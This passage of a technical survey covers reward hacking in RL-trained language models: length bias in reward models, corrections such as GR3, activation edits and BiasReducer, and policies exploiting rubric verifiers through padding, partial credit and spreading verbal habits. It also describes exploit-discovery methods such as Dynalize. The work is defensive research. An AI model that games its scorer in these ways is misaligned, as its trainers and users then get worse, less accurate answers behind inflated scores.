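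| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 40.1 (737) | 33.9 (1,993) | 44.1 (859) |

GR3 matched or beat ordinary GRPO in every row. The 8B model's answers grew during training and then shrank again, ending at close to their original length. On programming tasks with a 7B model, GR3 scored slightly lower than GRPO on both benchmarks (41.6 against 42.4, and 70.9 against 71.1) while using 32% and 56% fewer tokens.

This is much better than anything in the 2023 table, but the models, reward model and training algorithm are all different, so the rescaling rule can't be credited with all of the improvement. The comparison with ordinary GRPO is fairer, and it shows that the doubling in length wasn't necessary for the gain in these benchmark scores.

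### Subtracting what length is worth to the reward model

Instead of choosing a penalty, a developer can estimate how much the reward model pays for a feature and subtract that amount. In the notation of *Reward Bias Substitution*,

$$R' = R - g_i\,\phi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ is the feature, such as length, and $g_i$ is its coefficient in a regression of the reward on all the listed features. If 100 extra words go with 0.5 more reward, the padded bread answer loses about 0.26 relative to the plain one, because it has 51 more words. Nothing here depends on a yes-or-no flag, so there are no false positives in the usual sense. The cost falls instead on every long answer, including those that were better for being long.

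The effect of length also has to be estimated by comparing answers to the same prompt. Suppose the two answers to a simple question have 30 and 40 words and both score 1, and the two answers to a hard question have 300 and 310 words and both score 2. Length doesn't affect the score on either question, but a regression over all four answers gives a slope of 0.0037 per word. Subtracting this length effect from the scores puts the 40-word answer 0.037 behind the 30-word one, which creates a bias towards shorter answers.

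*Reward Bias Substitution* reports a similar result for a published correction that fits a smooth curve of reward against length. When AlpacaEval answers were pooled, the correction cut the average absolute correlation between reward and length across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. Within single prompts, however, the four newer reward models all ended with negative correlations, and in three of them the new correlation was stronger than the original. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, all five models ended with positive correlations.

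### Repairing the reward model

The most lasting option is to change the reward model, so that every later policy trains on the repaired version. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this with new preference pairs. They took pairs from the reward models' training data in which neither answer had the feature in question, had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing answer, and kept the original winner as the preferred answer. They then continued training the reward models on a mix of these pairs and ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

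The average miscalibration rate fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The rate fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Accuracy on RewardBench was essentially unchanged. With about 100 test pairs per feature, the changes for length, structure and sycophancy could well be noise.

This pattern would still be expected from the procedure. The answer with the feature loses in every new pair, so the pairs train the reward model to score answers lower for lists and agreement. That helps with jargon, which people mostly disliked, but not with structure, which people favored about as much as the reward models did. A false positive here means correcting a whole feature that didn't need it, and the mistake affects every policy trained afterwards.

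Fein and colleagues edited reward models for length in the same way as for hedging, without retraining them. They generated a concise correct answer (171 words on average) and a verbose correct answer (477 words) to each of a set of GSM8K questions. Subtracting the reward model's average activations for the concise answers from those for the verbose ones gives a direction $p$, scaled to length 1, that stands for verbosity. When the reward model reads a new answer with activations $h$, the edit removes the part of $h$ that lies along this direction,

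$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

and the reward model scores $h'$ instead.

Their tests show why it helps to measure a bias before correcting it. An older reward model, DeBERTa, gave verbose answers higher scores, but several newer ones penalised them so heavily that a wrong answer could outscore a verbose correct one. Developers had trained these newer models to avoid length bias and had apparently overcorrected. Skywork-Llama-8B overcorrected on these maths problems, yet its scores still rose with length on the broader prompts of RewardBench 2. It was also the reward model in the GR3 chat experiments, where ordinary GRPO doubled the length of answers. A length penalty that suits this model on chat could therefore make its scoring of mathematics worse.

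The edit narrowed the gap in both directions and lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers then had each of the five reward models pick the best of 64 answers. On GSM8K, the average size of the correlation between reward and length within a prompt fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the chosen answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. On AlpacaEval, the length-adjusted win rate improved for four of the five models. These gains are small, but evaluating the answers that reward models select is a better test than measuring accuracy on fixed pairs.

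BiasReducer, from Liu and colleagues, changes only the last step of the reward model, which multiplies the activations $h$ by a list of weights $w$ and adds a constant to get the score. The researchers first train detectors for seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emojis. For length, the training signal comes from word counts and from rewrites that lengthen or shorten an answer, so a crude count can be useful even where it would make a poor penalty. For each attribute $a$ they compute $C_a$, the covariance of the activations with the detector's output, and edit the weights to

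$$w' = w - s\,\frac{w \cdot C_a}{C_a \cdot C_a}\,C_a$$

With strength $s = 1$, the edited score has no covariance with the detector on the answers used for the fit. For each attribute, the researchers chose the value of $s$ that changed scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preferences by more than a fixed amount.

For a new set of answers, BiasReducer ranks the attributes in two ways, by how strongly the reward varies with each one and by how much each edit would change the scores. It adds the two ranks and applies the top few edits together, without needing human labels. With 100 answers, its choice matched the one from the full set 89% of the time.

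Average accuracy across five reward models rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on the hard part of RM-Bench, and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench, another test of bias. On Arena-StyleConflict it rose from 32.8% to 50.8%, which is still about chance.

The researchers also trained two policies with GRPO against one of the reward models, before and after the edit. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the policies' answers for quality out of ten and for unnecessary verbosity on a scale where lower is better.

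| Policy | Reward | Quality | Verbosity | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 291 |

In both cases, the edited reward produced shorter, less padded answers with no loss of judged quality. But this table, like the chat results for GR3, doesn't measure whether the answers became less accurate or more confident.

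### Shorter, more confident and less accurate

*Reward Bias Substitution* has the clearest evidence that this omission matters. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. The reward model was Skywork-Llama-8B again, with a simple penalty per token:

$$R' = R - c\,\frac{\ell}{100}$$

They used $c$ = 0, 4 and 8, with four runs of each. The table compares no penalty with the strongest one.

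| Measure | $c = 0$ | $c = 8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The third row shows the chance that a correct answer comes with higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 would be no better than guessing. TriviaQA is a set of factual questions that the model answers in its own words. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change.

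The length penalty shortened answers as intended, but the policy also became more confident and got many more trivia questions wrong. Training without a penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. The researchers call this reward bias substitution. Hedges make answers longer and reward models tend to score them lower, so cutting them can both reduce the penalty and raise the reward model's score.

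It is less clear how much of the damage came through confidence. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 points, and a penalty this harsh might harm a 3-billion-parameter model in other ways. At $c = 8$, the penalty subtracted 8 points of reward for 100 extra tokens, and under the Bradley-Terry formula an 8-point lead means a 99.97% chance of being preferred. A milder penalty, or a rule like GR3, may not have the same effect.

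A length penalty could also shift models towards telling people they were right. The same researchers collected 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after allowing for the model and the prompt. In the GRPO runs, however, the measured rate of sycophancy didn't change significantly.

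### Why a fixed test set misses the shift

Reward model benchmarks measure how the repaired reward model scores answers collected in advance. But a policy in training writes new answers, and their features may be correlated differently.

This invented example is simplified from the proof in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Suppose a reward model adds up length, confidence and accuracy with equal weight, and a repair removes length. If the three features are unrelated in the test set, the repair looks perfect there, because the score no longer depends on length and still weights confidence and accuracy exactly as before.

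Now suppose that the SFT model's longer answers tend to be less confident, because they contain more hedges, and more accurate, because they contain more working. Rewarding length had been encouraging hedges and working along with it. For normally distributed features, removing length from the reward changes the trained policy's averages by

$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length},\text{confidence})}{\lambda}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{accuracy}} = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length},\text{accuracy})}{\lambda}$$

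where $\lambda$ is the KL price and the covariances come from the SFT model's own answers. If these are −0.5 and 0.3 and $\lambda$ is 1, confidence rises by 0.5 and accuracy falls by 0.3. With a different SFT model, whose longer answers are less accurate, the same repair would raise accuracy.

The test set is identical in both cases, so every score computed from it is identical, even if the test set correctly labels the best answers. Adding more answers of the same kind doesn't help, because they don't show what the policy writes.

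The researchers advise running best-of-n selection or a short training run with the repaired reward, starting from at least two different models. The developer should then report how correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy changed. This can rule out a shift among the measured features, but not to features nobody measured. None of the 30 published repairs they surveyed met this standard. Quality fell in at least one setting for five of the repairs, including the activation edit from Fein and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the survey. That edit still improved results for four of the five reward models.

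### How accurate a flag has to be

Logging and regrading can work with a crude flag, because someone can measure and correct for errors in a log, and a good judge can overrule a mistaken flag before it affects training. Dropping answers is also fairly safe when flags are rare and spread over many kinds of question, but flags from a length rule are rarely spread that widely.

A fixed penalty is suitable only when the flag is nearly always right. That is probably true of flags for loops that run to the token limit and for an answer's praise of itself, since few users would miss either. It isn't true of flags for long answers or lists, because people often want them. For length, current evidence favors a gradual adjustment relative to the group, as in GR3, although nobody has yet shown that this avoids the loss of accuracy seen with the per-token penalty.

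To change the reward model so that it corrects for a feature such as bullet points, a developer needs both an accurate count of them and an estimate of how much people value them on the prompts in question. If that estimate is wrong, every policy trained on the repaired model will be too plain or too brief, and the benchmark used to approve the repair won't show it.

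## Which exploits do the rules miss, and how are new ones found?

The rules catch only the exploits that somebody thought to write a rule for. Suppose the padded bread answer had also cited a Danish study, invented by the policy, that found bread goes stale 3.7 times faster in the fridge. The citation would trip none of the rules described so far, because it is short, repeats nothing and contains no markdown or stock phrase.

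Invented detail is hard to catch with rules because it has no distinctive feature they can count. Rules written for known exploits also miss habits that develop in a single training run, such as the goblin mentions in OpenAI's models, and policies that earn rubric points by mentioning every item in ordinary prose. Finding these exploits usually requires a person or a language model to read the outputs.

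### Exploits that leave nothing to count

"Storage conditions can affect freshness in several ways" is vague, but a rule can't identify it by its words, because they all appear in good answers too. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models often disagree with people about vagueness, so the reward model's score is little help either.

Answers that only partly meet a rubric item are just as hard to detect from their wording. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* contains many examples. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, while a language model (the verifier) marked each rubric item as met or unmet. Three stronger models then marked the same answers. If the verifier marked an item as met but all three stronger models marked it as unmet, the researchers counted the verifier's mark as wrong.

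Of 53,447 cases in which the verifier wrongly gave credit, 36% involved an item that asked for several things and an answer that supplied only some of them. In 35%, the verifier credited something the answer merely implied or left out. In the other 29%, it accepted the right general topic, or a related idea, in place of the specific claim.

A better verifier helps much more than a text rule would. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the share of newly credited medical items that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

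The same study offers a warning sign that does not require knowing the exploit. The policy answers each question with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers then compute the probability it assigns to the same answer without the rubric. The gap between the two average log-probabilities narrows as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In the GPT-4o-mini runs, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the stronger models' scores peaked, while the verifier's own scores kept rising. Developers can use this sign to decide roughly when to stop training, but they still have to find out what went wrong.

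### Covering every item on the rubric

A verifier can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the three stronger models compared the trained policy with the original model. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
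|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to things an answer should contain and only 8.6% to accuracy or things it should avoid. Facts that belong in an answer are easy to list, but nobody can list every way an answer could be wrong. The policy improved most on items that asked for safety advice, meeting 60.4% of them, up from 25.6%. Checking answers against a list of stock disclaimers might have caught some of that gain.

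A length rule would have caught much of the rest. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778, a factor of 2.8, which explains the fall in conciseness. As the policy met more of the items that asked for content, its answers to the same prompt tended to get longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20), but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed (−0.01). This suggests that the answers contained more errors mainly because they made more claims. A length rule would have signalled a problem without identifying the false claims.

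It could also have missed one of the four runs entirely.

| Run | Growth in length | Change in overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, GPT-4o-mini | 4.1 times | −2.26 |
| Medical, GPT-OSS-120B | 2.8 times | −0.95 |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 2.4 times | −1.65 |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 1.6 times | −0.31 |

(The second row differs slightly from the first table, apparently because it uses one judge instead of three.)

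In the last run, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons, yet a rule that flags answers more than twice their original length would not flag its average answer. Length is also a poor guide to how much quality falls. The second run's answers grew more than the third's, but their quality fell less.

The 78.4% figure warrants some caution. The judges' instructions listed conciseness among the qualities to rate and told them to score a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. Those instructions are sensible for medical advice, but they partly determined the result. The judges were also language models, and people in arena votes often prefer the longer answer.

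The effect was weaker on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Judges without a rubric preferred the original model on 57% of prompts there, excluding ties. The researchers point to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to accuracy and things to avoid. But the rubrics can't explain these judges' weaker preference, because the judges never saw them and the policy hadn't trained on them. The different questions are a more likely reason.

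### Writing new penalties during training

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes Dynalize, a method that looks for new exploits while the policy trains. Every five steps, a large language model (GLM 5.2) reads 32 recent rollouts, two from each of 16 groups, along with their reward-model scores and labels showing whether each rollout's advantage is positive or negative. GLM 5.2 looks for flaws in the positive rollouts because training is about to reinforce them.

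When it finds a flaw in at least two groups, it writes a penalty with a short title and a description that a judge can check on a single answer. A second pass discards the penalty if an existing one already covers the same behaviour. At most one new penalty joins the list each time. A smaller model then checks every rollout against the whole list, and the reward becomes

$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda \sum_{j \in \mathcal{B}_t} h_j(x,y)$$

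where $\mathcal{B}_t$ is the list at step $t$, $h_j$ is 1 if the answer shows behaviour $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. An answer that triggers three penalties therefore loses 1.5 points. A penalty leaves the list when the sampled rollouts no longer trigger it.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps on two tasks. In one, it replied to patients as a counsellor, with a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. In the other, it wrote short stories, with a reward model trained on readers' preferences. They measured quality with separate benchmarks, MindEval (scored 1 to 6) for counselling and EQ-Bench Creative Writing (scored 0 to 100) for stories.

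| Task and reward | Best score | Average, steps 150–200 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 |

The policies trained on the reward model alone ended with higher reward-model scores on both tasks but lower benchmark scores. Dynalize did better than stopping early, since even its final benchmark scores beat the best ones from ordinary training. It slowed the decline but did not fully stop it, as its scores also fell after their peak.

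GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the benchmarks, which could have favoured Dynalize. Baldo and colleagues had two other models rate the same counselling conversations, and Dynalize's advantage remained. About half of that advantage comes from one of MindEval's five scales, which penalises repeated phrases and formulaic structure, so training against formulas would be expected to raise it. Scores on the other four scales also improved, which is better evidence that the replies got better.

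### "Okay" and "galactic"

Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and nearly every story came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. With Dynalize, "Okay" spread just as fast until the penalties included one for conversational filler.

String matching could easily catch both words. The pattern `^okay\b` finds the opener in lower-cased text, and a plain search finds "galactic". But nobody would have listed either word beforehand, because neither is a fault in itself. For example, a story about a space empire may well need "galactic".

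A developer can catch single words that are missing from the list by calculating the lift for every word in the policy's answers. "Galactic" would almost certainly have ranked near the top by lift. The developer can run the same count on the model's reasoning, where habits also spread. In the story run, the share of reasoning traces that named the online forum the prompts came from grew from 1% to 59%, although the reward model never scored the reasoning.

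Word counts wouldn't have found most of the other habits. Dynalize listed 20 penalties for counselling and 15 for stories. Simple rules could approximate perhaps ten of these, such as the penalties for several questions in one reply, dashes between nearly every clause, and a line from the prompt repeated as a refrain. No text pattern could detect a villain who gives up his whole worldview after one short speech, or a counsellor who tells patients what they have realised before they've said it.

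A length rule would again have given a partial warning, since at least 12 of the 20 counselling descriptions include longer replies as an effect of the habit. The rule could show that replies were growing, but developers would need the descriptions to know what to cut.

A habit has to be fairly common before Dynalize can find it. If a habit appears at random in 1% of answers, it has about a 4% chance of turning up in two of the 16 sampled groups. If it appears in 10% of answers, the chance is 84%. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't prevent an exploit, only respond to one that already appears in the rollouts.

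The penalties can also be wrong. The reward model learned from psychologists, but no psychologist has to approve the penalties. One penalty applies to replies that restate what the patient said for three or more sentences. Reflecting a patient's words back is an ordinary counselling technique, though three sentences may be too much. Another penalty applies to disclaimers such as "tell me if this misses the mark", partly because they make a reply sound less confident. But a counsellor should sound less confident when guessing, and earlier evidence on length penalties shows how easily training can remove useful expressions of doubt.

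### Retraining on the discovered habits

An obvious repair is to train the reward model to give low scores to everything on the list of penalties. Baldo and colleagues tried this for counselling. From the saved rollouts, they chose replies that had high reward-model scores and triggered no penalty, and paired each with a reply to the same prompt that triggered at least one. They added these roughly 15,000 new pairs to the original 30,000 and trained a new reward model.

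The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on test pairs (78.6% versus 78.5%), and policies exploited it too. MindEval scores rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. Running Dynalize with the new model kept scores higher and produced 15 penalties.

At least six of these 15 exploits closely match entries on the first list, including stacked questions, long restatements and explanations of why a technique works, although the researchers describe the two lists as mostly different. Others are clearly new, such as replies so short that they seem dismissive ("Night." or "Talk soon."), which suggests that the new reward model may have overcorrected for length. Retraining apparently left some old exploits in place and made room for new ones.

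Letting the policy continue its own conversations didn't solve the problem either. The reward model's input then included earlier replies, so it might have penalized a repeated opener, but the benchmark score still rose and fell as before.

### Searching for candidates before training

A developer can also look for exploits in the scorer before any policy has learned them. RewardExplainer, from He and colleagues, proposes features and tests each one with the two-way edits described earlier. It then uses the features that pass both tests as preferred examples to train the model that proposes them, so later proposals are better.

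A feature that passes both tests does raise the reward, but it may be a good feature. In one example, the prompt asks why cattle can fly, and the lower-scoring answer rambles about mammals. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of that answer raised its reward from 0.30 to 3.03, which was right because the addition corrects the prompt's false premise.

The six possible exploits in RM-Mistral-7B mentioned earlier also include padding, needlessly formal language, repetition of the user's details, and applications that nobody asked about. He et al. added such features to losing answers and retrained the reward model on them. Its score on a test of reward hacking rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised the score to 76.2, so the discovered features account for less than a third of the gain.

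In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) looked for the reasons behind LLM judges' preferences without proposing any in advance. They took about 27,700 pairs of answers, converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and subtracted one list in each pair from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes its input with only a few active features at a time, then learned 32 recurring kinds of difference.

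GPT-5.1 described each feature after reading the five pairs where it was strongest. A second model checked each description on 100 other pairs, and 18 of the 32 descriptions passed. Wedgwood and colleagues then compared how each feature related to the verdicts of three LLM judges and of people. All three judges favoured answers that stressed concrete structures and measurable processes over flexibility and uncertainty, while people tended to prefer the opposite. A developer who trains against one of these judges could test that feature first.

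This method also misses a lot. The 32 features predicted the judges' choices with a score of 0.61 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Networks trained directly on the choices scored 0.81 to 0.84, but yielded at most six features that anyone could describe. Rules therefore can't yet be written for much of what sways these judges, because no one has been able to describe it.

### From a finding to a rule

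However a candidate exploit is found, the next step is to test it with counterfactual pairs, such as the same reply with and without the "Okay" opener. If the reward model's scores don't change, penalising the word would not fix the real exploit.

People then need to compare the same pairs. If most of them prefer the version with the feature, the reward model is right to score that version higher. Single pairs aren't enough to judge a habit like opening with "Okay", because nobody minds it once. The judges should see a whole conversation in which every reply starts that way.

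A feature that passes these checks can go on the list, first as a count in the log and later as a penalty if its flags are accurate enough. Someone should also check whether it overlaps with existing rules. Despite its duplicate filter, Dynalize's first list has several entries about over-explaining a technique. If two of them are active at once, a response loses a full point for one fault instead of half a point.

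There should also be a way to retire rules, since each one can misfire and each one that uses a judge adds to the cost. When retiring a rule, it's safer to drop the penalty but keep counting how often the habit appears. Dynalize added its penalty for overlong stories at step 25 and had to bring it back at step 45. A small sample can also miss a habit that persists. If 5% of answers still show it, a random sample of 32 has a 19% chance of containing none of them.

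A pattern gives the same result on the same text for ever, but a rule that relies on a judge can change when someone updates the judge. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* proposes scoring a frozen set of answers at intervals and calculating

$$\text{drift} = 1 - \mathrm{corr}(s_t, s_0)$$

where $s_0$ holds the original scores and $s_t$ the current ones. The measure is still untested, and it has a blind spot. If the judge becomes equally stricter about every answer, the correlation stays at 1 and the drift at zero, so the developer should track the average score too.
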